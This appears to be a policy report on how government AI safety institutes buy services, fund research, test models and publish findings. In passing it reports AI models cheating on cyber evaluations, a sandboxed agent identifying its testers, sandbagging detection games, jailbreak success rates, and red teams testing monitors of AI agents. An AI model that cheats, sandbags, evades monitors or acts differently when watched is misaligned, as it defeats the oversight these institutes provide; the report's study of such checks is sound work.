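| 3 | Loss of human control over AI | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 and 6 | Sociotechnical risks (5); software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents (6) | €2.28 million together |

The office had launched the tender by 17 July 2025, when BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) appeared. Bids were due on 25 August, which gave bidders more than five weeks to prepare. The winner of the first lot announced its success on 2 February 2026, more than five months after the deadline. These periods exclude the time officials spent writing the specification.

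The pace of AI development makes such a timetable risky. In July 2026 Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that breaking up DSIT would take 12 months, which he equated to three generations of frontier models (Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). At that rate, with a new generation every four months, more than one would have come out between the launch of the EU tender and the winner's announcement, and about nine more would follow during the three-year contract.

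A test written into the specification at the start might no longer work by the time the contractor delivers it. The newest models might answer every question correctly, so their scores would no longer differ. They might use tools that the test software cannot handle, or their developers might have trained them on the questions.

The Commission avoided much of this problem by mainly buying services. Contractors hold workshops to identify how harm might occur, brief officials on new developments, and carry out red-teaming and uplift studies on demand. They also build tests that only the Commission can see. The six subjects are harder to change, and if a serious new risk fits none of them, the office may have to run another tender.

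The sums are small for such a long process. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, FAR.AI (2026) announced that it would lead the first lot with SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors. The budget is €1.8 million over three years, an average of €100,000 a year for each of the six participants. That would pay for about one experienced researcher at each, with little left for computing or laboratory work.

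Experience with public contracts may also help a bidder. The LessWrong post presented the tender as an example of the opportunities that AI safety groups were missing. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* announced that the policy consultancy had won the lot on sociotechnical risks. But newcomers such as FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022, can win too.

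### Access to computing

In 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce wanted its researchers to have the resources they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. It worked with No10 Data Science, the prime minister's data team, to get computing power for work such as fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and interpretability research (the study of how models work internally). Using another unit's systems probably got the researchers started sooner than buying their own would have. Testing a company's unreleased model takes less public computing, since the model normally runs on the company's machines.

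Britain also has a shared public computing service for researchers, the AI Research Resource. It includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that opened in July 2025. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government promised in June 2025 to expand the service twentyfold. It lists this separately from AISI's budget, so any computing time the institute gets on these machines would be in addition to that budget.

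Computing is hard to buy because nobody knows how much researchers will need in two years. A tender for cloud computing, BWL Group's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute*, dealt with this by requiring the supplier to provide a baseline capacity, add extra GPUs (the chips that run AI models) on demand, monitor use and forecast demand. The government pays for some idle chips when demand is low, but researchers do not have to wait for a new contract when it rises.

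DSIT hired specialists to help with these decisions. Stotles' *AIRR Programme Lead and Design Support* records a £498,300 contract with Red Oak Consulting for advice on buying cloud services and supercomputers. This is a lot to spend on advice, but choosing the wrong supercomputer could waste far more.

### The American center's budget

Reports of CAISSI's funding in 2026 differ because some leave out a loan. ABC News reported an annual allocation of $10 million, which is the center's regular money from Congress, while Transformer put its funding for the year at about $15 million. The center also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal agencies' technology. The loan covers two years, so it adds $5 million to 2026.

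The loan dates from July 2024, when the center was still the US AI Safety Institute. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) lists $13.8 million for the Energy and Commerce departments together. FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* gives Energy's share as $3.8 million, which leaves $10 million for Commerce.

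A temporary loan is suitable for buying equipment or hiring a contractor, but not for paying a permanent researcher's salary. If the center has to repay the loan from later budgets, it will have less to spend in those years. Congress could provide a more lasting increase, although the House spending limit holds one bill to $20 million. Transformer reported that the draft of a broader bill would authorise $100 million, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

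### Annual budgets compared

In October 2025, DSIT (2025) planned to cut AISI's annual budget from £66 million to £60 million for the next four years, enough to "maintain current operations". The table converts pounds to dollars at the rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which valued £120 million at $161 million.

| Organisation and year | Annual budget | In US dollars |
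|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025–26 | £66 million | $89 million |
| AISI, 2026–27, as planned | £60 million | $81 million |
| CAISSI, regular budget | $10 million | $10 million |
| CAISSI, 2026, with half the loan | $15 million | $15 million |
| ARIA, 2026–27, all fields of science | £220 million | $295 million |

The figures in the table also account for two ratios that seem to conflict. ABC News reported that the American center gets about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which is $10 million divided by $81 million. Transformer wrote that AISI has almost six times as much as the American center, which fits $89 million divided by $15 million. The New York Times compared £360 million of government backing for AISI with the American center's $10 million for 2026. This greatly exaggerates the gap, because the British figure covers several years.

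HM Treasury promised AISI an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and the Budget of 28 October confirmed the sum (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026). The Treasury's announcement gave no period for the spending. If AISI spread the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget would rise to £100 million (about $134 million).

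ARIA has a larger budget, but AI safety is only one of its subjects. It is also exempt from the ordinary procurement rules. The EU AI Office does not fit in the table because its tender covers only outside help, not the office's own staff. The tender is worth about €3 million a year if all six lots run for three years.

### Partnerships without payment

CAISSI's small budget gives it good reason to look for partners that will work without pay. In February 2025 it announced a cooperative research and development agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds testing systems for governments and businesses. Under such an agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, expertise and equipment but cannot pay its partner.

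The first result, DualChem, appeared on 28 October 2026. It contains 600 chemistry questions about knowledge that people could use for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a substance. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models usually answered a question even when they identified it as potentially dangerous, and they did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

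The finding about refusals is useful to anyone designing safeguards. The accuracy scores are weaker evidence of danger, because a model's correct answer to a chemistry question does not show that a novice could use it in a laboratory. An uplift study would test that more directly, but it costs more.

The agreement did not save much time. The benchmark came out 20 months after the announcement, or about five generations of models by Tarassenko's estimate. The center changed its name twice and its leadership several times in that period, which may have contributed to the delay. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government had chosen the benchmark's subject, chemistry.

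Scale also gains from the arrangement. Fenkell said the company could easily build similar tests in any field the government cared about. If CAISI later pays for some, Scale will know what the center wants better than competitors that had no chance to do the first job. CAISI already pays for some outside work. SecureBio (2026) described its EU contract as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI. Scale's private clients may also want good scores on the tests.

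### Slow purchasing or too little money

A researcher waiting for computing power may not know whether the budget is too small or purchasing is too slow. One test is whether a larger budget would have brought the equipment sooner. For CAISSI it often would have, because $15 million could not buy the resources AISI has, however fast the purchasing. More money would have done less to shorten the months the EU office spent choosing contractors, though it could have bought more work from them.

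The National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) found that DSIT had spent £735.5 million less than its estimate that year, over 11 times AISI's budget for the following year. This shows that a department can have plenty of money while one of its teams runs short. It does not show that AISI had money to spare or that slow procurement caused the underspend, because DSIT also funded universities, broadband and space programmes, and a delay to one large project can leave a great deal unspent.

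In 2025 DSIT adopted a more flexible approach to its research budget, which let it move some money between financial years and transfer unspent funds to other programmes. For AISI this could reduce the pressure to finish contracts by 31 March, a deadline that suits accounting better than research. But AISI's move to the Cabinet Office may cause new delays, because the institute had relied on a purchasing team that DSIT shared with the energy department.

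### Why governments compete and audit

Competition helps a department find suppliers it did not know about and makes favouritism harder in a field where many people know one another. One AISI research contract drew 18 bids, which suggests that AISI could choose from more than a few familiar suppliers. In October 2025 AISI paid SaferAI £63,543, without competition, to review its own methods of assessing risk. DSIT (2025) gave the reason as an "absence of competition for technical reasons". This may well be true, since few organisations can do such work, but outsiders cannot check it from that phrase.

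DSIT gave a much fuller explanation for a £720,000 direct award to Mila, a research institute in Montreal, to help produce the International AI Safety Report. Ministers had appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair the report. DSIT argued in *International Resource* (2025) that the writers had to answer to him, and that only his institute could employ them on those terms. The argument is reasonable, but it means choosing the chair largely settled who would get the contract. DSIT assessed conflicts of interest and published its reasoning on 23 April 2025, eight days before it could sign, which gave potential rivals a chance to object. It published the award notice on 19 May.

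Transparency also depends on giving contract notices clear titles. DSIT titled the notice for the Prolific contract "5000000", apparently the contract's value in pounds, and the SaferAI notice "Justification". Anyone searching for AISI's contracts by title would miss both.

The case for public money is strongest where testers would otherwise need help from the companies they test, which would bring those companies closer to "marking their own homework", as the Frontier AI Taskforce put it. Even with public money, AISI relies on developers' goodwill for access, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Competition between suppliers cannot solve this, because only Anthropic can supply an unreleased Anthropic model.

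The British government is accepting more help of this kind. Its planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The lab will detect biological threats, not judge those companies, so the conflict is milder than it would be at AISI. But the credits give the lab a reason to build its systems around the donors' models, which would make switching expensive. The same government will have to decide what to do when AISI finds a serious fault in one of those models.

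## Uncertain findings and the demand for definite deliverables

AISI has to find a serious fault in a model before anyone can decide what to do about it, and officials will want to know by when. Departments plan their work as a list of commitments, each with a date, an output they can check, a recommendation and the name of the person responsible. All four requirements are reasonable. A minister may have to answer questions in Parliament on a fixed date, the accounting officer has to show what the money bought, and officials need to know whom to ask when the work goes wrong.

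Testers can supply the date and the name, because they can always report what they have found so far by a deadline. The checkable output and the recommendation are harder to supply.

### Counting outputs

The Trump administration has asked NIST for both definite deliverables and research. NIST (2026) lists publishing guidelines for federal agencies that evaluate AI systems, and convening meetings at least twice a year to share what people have learned about building evaluations. Anyone can check whether the agency has done these things. The list also includes measuring how much AI increases productivity at realistic tasks in several fields, a research question that nobody can promise to answer well by a given date. A team that has to report progress on all of these tasks will be tempted to put the meetings ahead of the research.

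The AI Security Institute's early progress reports also consisted largely of things that are easy to count. In May 2024 it reported its first technical blog post, the release of its testing software, a planned office in San Francisco, a partnership with Canada and a technical team of more than 30. By November it had evaluated 16 models. These reports showed that the institute was active, as a new organisation has to, but they did not measure whether anyone was safer.

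The number of models tested and the number of flaws found would make poor targets, because an organisation could meet the first with shallow tests and the second by attacking the weakest models. Harm prevented would be the right thing to count, but nobody can observe accidents that did not happen.

Official rules can discourage false certainty. A 2025 executive order told American agencies to follow the principles of "gold standard science", one of which is to communicate error and uncertainty. *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025) sets out how the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American biomedical research, plans to comply.

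### Why a failed test proves little

Suppose a model has a flaw, such as a way around its safeguards, and each independent attempt to find it succeeds with probability *q*. The probability that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, thirty attempts will miss it about 4% of the time. If the chance is 1%, thirty attempts will miss it about 74% of the time, and it would take about 300 to bring that down to 5%. In both cases a miss leaves the testers with thirty failed attempts, and they do not know how likely each attempt was to succeed.

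Neither figure is the probability that the model has a flaw, which also depends on how likely a flaw seemed before testing. If officials initially put that probability at 50%, thirty failed attempts to expose a flaw should lower it to about 4% in the first case, but only to about 43% in the second. Rare flaws still matter, because the public will make far more attempts than the testers did. If one attempt in 10,000 exposes a flaw, thirty tests will almost certainly miss it, but users making 100,000 attempts will almost certainly find it.

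Real attempts are not independent, because the same few people make them with the same software and the same ideas about how to attack. Whatever makes the first attempt fail may make the rest fail too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the testers' software lacks a tool the model needs, in which case every attempt fails. If *q* is still 10% when the software works, the chance of missing the flaw in thirty attempts rises from 4% to 23%, and more attempts with the same software cannot bring that chance below 20%.

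Varying the method helps. NIH distinguishes replicability, which means getting the same result from the same experiment, from reproducibility, where independent researchers reach the same conclusion by different methods. After one team has failed thirty times, a second team with different tools is probably worth more than another thirty attempts by the first.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has found several causes of error that are common in its field. Evaluators usually cap the computing power that an AI agent may use on a task. In mid-2026 AISI reported that raising the cap changed how capable the agents seemed, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the frontier appeared to move. A test with a low cap can therefore miss capabilities that a well-funded attacker would discover. In another experiment, an agent inside a closed test environment worked out the institute's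 name and the identity of a human operator, despite the engineers' initial countermeasures. A model that recognises who is testing it might behave differently during the test.

Secrecy also weakens the evidence. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that AISI agreed not to enter classified information into models running on the companies' computers. Irving explained that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead, since a model that gave detailed advice on it could do the same for a dangerous one. This is a sensible way to test what the model knows but a poor way to test its safeguards, which should allow questions about the harmless virus and block those about the dangerous one.

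A successful attack is much firmer evidence, but people can still read too much into a high score. NIST warns that claims about an AI system's abilities often don't match what the test measured, as when someone treats accuracy on a set of maths problems as a measure of mathematical reasoning. Models may also cheat, and in July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

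### No safety certificates

For these reasons, UK AISI has kept to its founding policy of not designating any model as safe. On its first anniversary, in November 2024, it wrote that its tests were not "government safety certificates". Irving told TIME that the science of evaluations was not strong enough to rule out all risks with confidence. He thought more confidence would take far more resources, and that with the access AISI then had, some of the necessary experiments could only be done inside the companies.

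There is also a political reason to refuse. A certificate would make the government partly answerable for a product it did not build and cannot withdraw, and the developer would mention the certificate in its advertising.

Careful wording can be lost when officials summarise findings for a minister. Two people told TIME that AISI's test of Google's Gemini Ultra before its release had found no significant previously unknown risks. After two or three officials have shortened that sentence for a briefing, it could easily read "AISI found Gemini safe". A good report would put what the testers did not try next to what they found, where it is harder to cut.

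AISI refuses to certify, which leaves ministers without the recommendation they wanted. It instead offers its results as a basis for deciding whether, when and how to intervene. Governments could make that decision easier by agreeing on thresholds in advance. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 28 international partners agreed that frontier models should not have certain capabilities without suitable safeguards. By January 2025 AISI was working on capability thresholds that could trigger stricter regulation.

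Thresholds suit officials because everyone knows the rule before the result comes in. A score above the threshold is a reason to act, but a score below it does not show that the model is safe. The government could allow for this by setting the threshold well below the level that worries it, though this would cause some false alarms. Ministers should decide how many false alarms to accept, because that decision involves weighing safety against the cost to industry.

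### Which research fits a delivery plan

Irving's *Reflections on AISI* arranges the institute's work along a spectrum, from risks that are already here to risks that may never appear. Safeguards against misuse, such as using a model to make biological weapons, are at the near end. Developers largely agree on how the harm would happen and have defences in place that AISI can try to break. A manager can plan this work fairly easily by assigning a team, setting a date and asking how long the safeguards held. Davies's team, for example, needed six hours to get hacking tips from an OpenAI model, a result that is easy to include in a progress report.

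Loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, is harder to plan for. *Reflections on AISI* explains that people disagree widely about how plausible the threat is and what form it would take. When AISI began its research on control, no developer had defences to test, so researchers had to simulate them, with one team building a defence and another attacking it. Researchers doing such work can commit to running an experiment by March, but not to producing a risk estimate that all the developers will accept.

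OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors that check AI agents' actions for signs of trouble, and by July 2026 AISI's control red team was testing companies' internal monitors. This part of the work has become easier to plan. If officials had insisted from the start on having real defences to test, AISI would have had much less experience when the monitors arrived.

Irving considers alignment harder still. He described his own future work on it as a portfolio of bets, none of them very likely to succeed. AISI's grant programme, the Alignment Project, takes a similar approach and announced 60 funded projects in February 2026. If each project had an independent 5% chance of an important result, the programme would have about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), but a report that marked each project separately would list an average of 57 failures.

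These projects are not independent, since several may rely on the same assumption about how future models will work. An official who cannot judge the research can still ask whether the projects rest on different assumptions. It also makes sense to set deadlines for finishing experiments and deciding whether to continue, rather than for making discoveries.

A department that funds work according to the strength of the evidence will favour risks that are already here. Irving calls this the "evidence dilemma" and hopes that governments will work on both present and future risks. A risk that lacks evidence is difficult for an accounting officer because an imaginary risk would lack it too.

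### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It gives officials something closer to a recommendation while keeping the reasoning open to challenge. Older industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). The company that wants to release the product usually has to make the argument, so it bears the burden of proof.

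A developer might argue that a new model is not good enough at hacking to be dangerous. UK AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, written with the Centre for the Governance of AI, provides a pattern for such arguments. In a simple version, the developer would list the ways a hacker could use the model, choose test tasks to represent each one, and show that the model fails the tasks even with good tools and plenty of computing power. A critic can then challenge one step, perhaps by naming a method of attack missing from the list.

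In February 2025 the AI Security Institute described how an organisation could use such a document. The writer sends it to a red team, which either returns it with objections or approves it and passes it to a decision-maker. This procedure resembles bureaucracy as Weber described it, with separate offices, a written record and someone at the end who has to decide.

UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* (August 2024) accepts a red team's failed attacks as evidence of safety only if there are positive reasons to trust the search, such as the team's skill and its incentive to succeed. At the time, AISI did not think anyone could write a full safety case for models much more advanced than the existing ones. Researchers disagreed about whether such models would try to get round safety measures and whether people could supervise systems more capable than themselves.

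AISI therefore planned to produce sketches, which set out the argument and the evidence it would need, including experiments that nobody had done yet. A sketch is a good compromise between the two cultures because researchers can finish one by a deadline without pretending to know more than they do, and a funder can use the gaps to choose the next experiments.

UK AISI pointed out that frontier AI lacks the established theory and practice of the older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which re-examines AI safety cases starting from the use of safety cases in safety-critical systems, describes the "alignment safety case" as the approach that frontier developers have adopted. If governments begin to require these documents, the result may be what Merton called the displacement of goals, with officials checking that a developer has submitted one and paying less attention to the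 quality of its argument.

AISI set up a Safety Case Team shortly after Irving arrived in 2024, and later split it into several teams. He explained in *Reflections on AISI* that the type of oversight work varies across the spectrum of risks. It takes different skills to break a deployed safeguard, simulate a defence that no company has built, and work out why a future system might be trustworthy, even if all three could end up in the same safety case.

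### Drafts, comments and consensus

NIST puts more effort than AISI into getting people to agree on methods. For example, it issued a draft on uplift studies, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on 24 November 2026 and gave people 90 days to comment (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

Agreement is valuable here because small choices can change what readers conclude from an uplift study. In a study of 200 people, the average size AISI planned for its own, 4 of the 100 people without the model might complete the task, compared with 8 of the 100 with it. One team might report that the model doubled the success rate, and another that it added four percentage points. A third might report no reliable effect, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 11. All three would be right, but a minister who received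 these reports from three countries would think the experts disagreed. The teams would also need to agree on who counts as a novice and whether the people without the model may use a search engine.

NIST followed the same route for automated benchmarks, in which a computer scores a model's answers to many questions. In January 2026 it opened a 60-day comment period on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The agency wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". It asked readers which practices in the draft were already well established, which important ones were missing and what was wrong or unclear. Journals usually consult a few chosen experts, but here anyone could email comments in any form, from a rival laboratory to an official who buys software. NIST did not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders might never learn which criticisms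 it had rejected.

In *NIST benchmark reliability*, researchers at Princeton urged the agency to treat reliability as an objective separate from accuracy. An agent that completes every task half the time can have the same average score as one that always completes the same half of the tasks, but a business or a criminal could depend only on the second.

The most obvious drawback of consultation is delay. Ninety days is about three-quarters of a model generation by Tarassenko's estimate, and NIST still has to revise the draft afterwards. Other consultations take longer. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants on 14 May 2026, and announced the resulting report on 2 November in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The report identified areas for future work, including updates to NIST's guidelines on responding to cyberattacks.

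Documents written by consensus may also leave out the most useful questions. In July 2026 an international network of government AI institutes published a document on best practice in evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026). It excluded red-teaming, most of the special problems of testing agents, and advice on how to build an evaluation. It also excluded the interpretation of results, which is what ministers most need help with. The scope was narrow for practical reasons, and the document refers readers to other guidance on agents, including NIST's work on benchmarks. Still, a body that waited for international consensus before testing agents would have missed many of the most important developments of the past year.

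Governments reach consensus partly by negotiating. After a meeting of the network in San Diego produced a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluations, NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would continue to advocate for American interests in these discussions as well as for good measurement. A method that every government accepts might therefore be the best one available or just the one nobody objected to.

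The delay does less harm if testers start using a draft immediately, which they can do because NIST's guidelines are voluntary. Some of the slow work also has lasting value. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released draft terms for attacks on AI agents, intended as a common language for later standards. New models will replace current ones while people debate the definitions, but agreeing on what counts as an attack makes results from different laboratories much easier to compare.

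### What happened when a funder tolerated failure

Standards and safety cases do little for researchers who need years to find out whether an idea works. The biologist Mario Capecchi was in this position in 1980, when he asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, which was on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent most of the money on it anyway, and it worked. Four years after his first application, the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had not followed their advice. He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

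One success is not enough to justify a policy, because scientists who ignored their reviewers and found nothing don't get written about. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research organisation, with similar scientists who depended on NIH. HHMI chose "people, not projects", typically funded them for five years at a time and was lenient at the first review. Scientists it dropped got two more years of funding while they looked for another source. A standard NIH grant lasted three to five years and paid for a specific project with defined deliverables. The scientist could easily lose the funding if the project failed.

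The study, published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2011, started with 73 HHMI scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 and a comparison group of 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. The economists removed people who had no close match in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to the prize winners whose earlier records most resembled those of the HHMI scientists, and compared how each group's output changed over time.

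Azoulay and colleagues estimated that HHMI funding increased a scientist's publications by 39%, papers among the most-cited 5% in the life sciences by 55%, and papers among the most-cited 1% by 97%. HHMI scientists also published about 35% more "flops", which they defined as papers that did worse than the scientist's own least successful paper from before the appointment. The HHMI group also changed direction more, with less overlap between the keywords on their earlier and later papers.

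The flops are weaker evidence of risk-taking than they seem. Scientists who publish more papers will have more flops even if they take no extra risks. The flop figure comes from a simpler comparison that did not track changes over time, and in that comparison HHMI scientists published about a quarter more papers overall. Much of the increase in flops could therefore come from volume, but the increase in top papers is too large to explain this way.

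It is less clear that tolerance of failure caused the HHMI scientists' results. HHMI picked its scientists for their promise, and its judges may have noticed qualities that publication records do not show. It also gave them generous budgets. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledged that HHMI scientists did not publish more papers per dollar than those on NIH grants. The programme combined money, time, freedom and expert feedback, and the study cannot show how much each contributed. It also does not show that the approach would work for less exceptional scientists.

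The economists did not intend their results as a criticism of NIH. A public agency has to spread its money across many institutions, and decisions about projects are easier to defend to Congress than decisions about people. The same applies to an AI safety institute that hires from a small circle of researchers who know one another.

The two groups of biologists performed about equally well for three years, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. But AISI's appointments by exception last only two years. The comparison is loose because AI experiments can be much quicker than experiments on mice, but an institute that judges its alignment researchers after 18 months might well do so before the benefits of freedom appear.

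### Telling a good failure from weak work

Tolerance of failure can also protect people who are doing poor work. Anyone can describe a wasted year as an ambitious risk, and an official without technical training will find that hard to dispute. Even ARIA, which Parliament allows to back research that will probably fail, needs a way to distinguish poor work from good research that failed.

HHMI was more lenient at the first review than at the second. In the sample studied by Azoulay and colleagues, 15.5% of the scientists lost their funding at the end of the first term, and 28.3% of the rest lost it at the end of the second. Recent achievements had little effect on the first decision but a large effect on the second. The review took about six weeks, compared with at least three months for an NIH grant. Scientists submitted a brief plan and only their five best papers from the past five years,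 so they gained nothing by padding the list. They then defended their work in person before eminent scientists from outside HHMI.

An AI safety institute could use a similar review with shorter terms, and judge each experiment separately from its result. Before starting work, the researchers would write down the question, the result that would make them give up and the date when they would decide. If the idea failed, the reviewers would ask whether the experiment could have shown success and whether the team recorded what it did. A failed experiment that met both conditions would still have ruled something out, but otherwise the money would have been wasted, even if the idea was good.

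Institutes can check their testers by planting flaws for them to find. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published the results of one such exercise, an "auditing game" that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. If a team regularly finds planted flaws, its failure to find one in a new model is stronger evidence that the model has none. The team's success rate is probably an optimistic estimate of *q*, since real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, but officials could at least use it instead of relying on the testers' confidence in themselves.

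Review takes time from the people best able to do the research. Azoulay and colleagues doubted that HHMI could expand its programme greatly without lowering the quality of its feedback. AI safety has fewer senior experts than biology, and many of them have ties to the companies whose models the institutes test. Independent reviewers also need the records of an experiment, including failed attempts, and some of these records contain company secrets or instructions for an attack.

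## Publishing and withholding results

An institute also can't tell the public everything it finds, because some findings contain company secrets or instructions for attacks. Merton described norms under which scientists publish what they find, but staff at an AI safety institute usually report a serious flaw to the model's developer first, and sometimes to an intelligence agency. Many findings are never shared more widely.

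### Who can stop a finding

Several people can delay, edit or stop a finding before it reaches the public, for good reasons or bad ones.

| Who | What they can do | A good reason | A bad reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Leave the result unwritten | The test was flawed | The result is dull |
| Internal reviewers | Edit, delay or reject the draft | Errors or hazardous detail | Fear of annoying a company |
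| Developer | Ask for time or changes, or withdraw access | An unfixed flaw or a trade secret | Bad publicity |
| Security agency | Classify material or object to its release | Secret knowledge of weapons | Rivalry with another agency |
| Minister or department | Choose the date or refuse release | Talks with an ally | Embarrassment |

A developer has more influence over what is published than its formal powers suggest. According to The New York Times, AISI's red team shares the flaws it finds with the company, which tries to fix them and reports back. Waiting for the fix before publishing is sensible. AISI also cannot compel a company to provide its next model, and Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, which he thought was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. Testers may therefore hesitate to criticise a company harshly even if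 it never threatens them.

Developers can also publish a finding in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Transformer noted in July 2026 that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American center, CAISI. Readers can't tell whether CAISI found nothing new or the companies left its findings out, because the developer decides what goes into the card.

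Elections can delay publication too. Under civil-service rules, departments must hold back announcements that could influence the campaign before a British general election. The rules applied for about six weeks before the July 2024 election, roughly a third of a model generation by Tarassenko's estimate. There is no documented case of the rules delaying an AISI finding. The institute released its results on Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, a few weeks before local and devolved elections, when a milder version of the rules usually applies.

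### The bargain with developers

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that the leading AI companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. His officials had not yet agreed with the companies what this meant. According to TIME, the government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model and study how it works inside.

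The companies refused. They had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft, and if they gave the weights to one government, others would ask. Officials found they could run their intended tests through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. Irving did not rule out asking again if AISI built a team that could use the weights.

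Testing on a company's own computers also risked letting its employees watch. Some researchers feared that the company could then adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour in those particular tests. The companies agreed not to log AISI's tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, AISI agreed to keep classified information out of the models.

These terms probably make results easier to publish in one way, since a test that contains no state secrets needs less censorship, but they also make disputes over results harder to settle. If a company denies that its model gave a dangerous answer, it has no log to check, so AISI needs to keep good records. Because AISI lacked the weights, it could report what a model did but often couldn't explain why.

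### Mythos and the British institute's disclosures

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it feared that people would use the model to find and exploit security flaws. AISI published its findings six days later. This was fast for a government body and shows that the layers of review need not take months.

AISI's published results give scores without explaining how to carry out an attack, so a bank's security team can use them to judge how urgently to repair its systems, while a criminal learns little from them. On AISI's hardest set of hacking tasks, Mythos succeeded 68.6% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 71.4%, Digital Today reported. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to solve one task that AISI thought might take a human expert 12 hours. It also completed the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in two of ten attempts, but no model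 managed a similar attack on industrial control systems.

Mythos was an easy case in one respect, because Anthropic had already said publicly that the model was dangerous and AISI's results supported the company's account. A harder test of AISI's independence would be to publish just as quickly when it finds that a company's safety claims are wrong.

UK AISI keeps some results private. On its first anniversary, it wrote that it could not release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. TIME reported in January 2025 that the institute, citing security and intellectual property, often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them. In May 2026, The New York Times found that the institute still shared much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

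Security is a good reason to withhold a working attack, but a much weaker reason to conceal that a company has fixed the flaw. If the company has done nothing, saying so publicly might attract attackers, but keeping it secret indefinitely removes one of the few pressures on the company to act.

### The June 2026 halt

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. The pause was to last while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction. The officials were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological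 weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing the results inside government.

The center had published results on American models under President Biden. In late 2024 it and AISI tested a version of Anthropic's Claude before release and found that users could "routinely" get around its safeguards. The model assessments the center lists from September 2025 onward all concern Chinese models. The first found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models (NIST, 2025). In November 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to be China's most capable model but still behind the leading American ones. A report on DeepSeek V4 Pro followed on 1 May 2026. The pause therefore interrupted a series of reports on foreign competitors that the administration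 had strong political reasons to welcome.

President Trump had signed the executive order on 2 June. It called for a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days. According to a letter about the halt from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the order also directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for models' cyber capabilities. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

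A developer could thus learn that its model had crossed the threshold but never see the test. One reason to keep such tests secret is that they may reveal what the NSA knows about attacks. Another is that a company that saw the questions could train its model on them. But if a test is secret, only people with clearance can check it for mistakes, and they may all work for agencies that helped design it.

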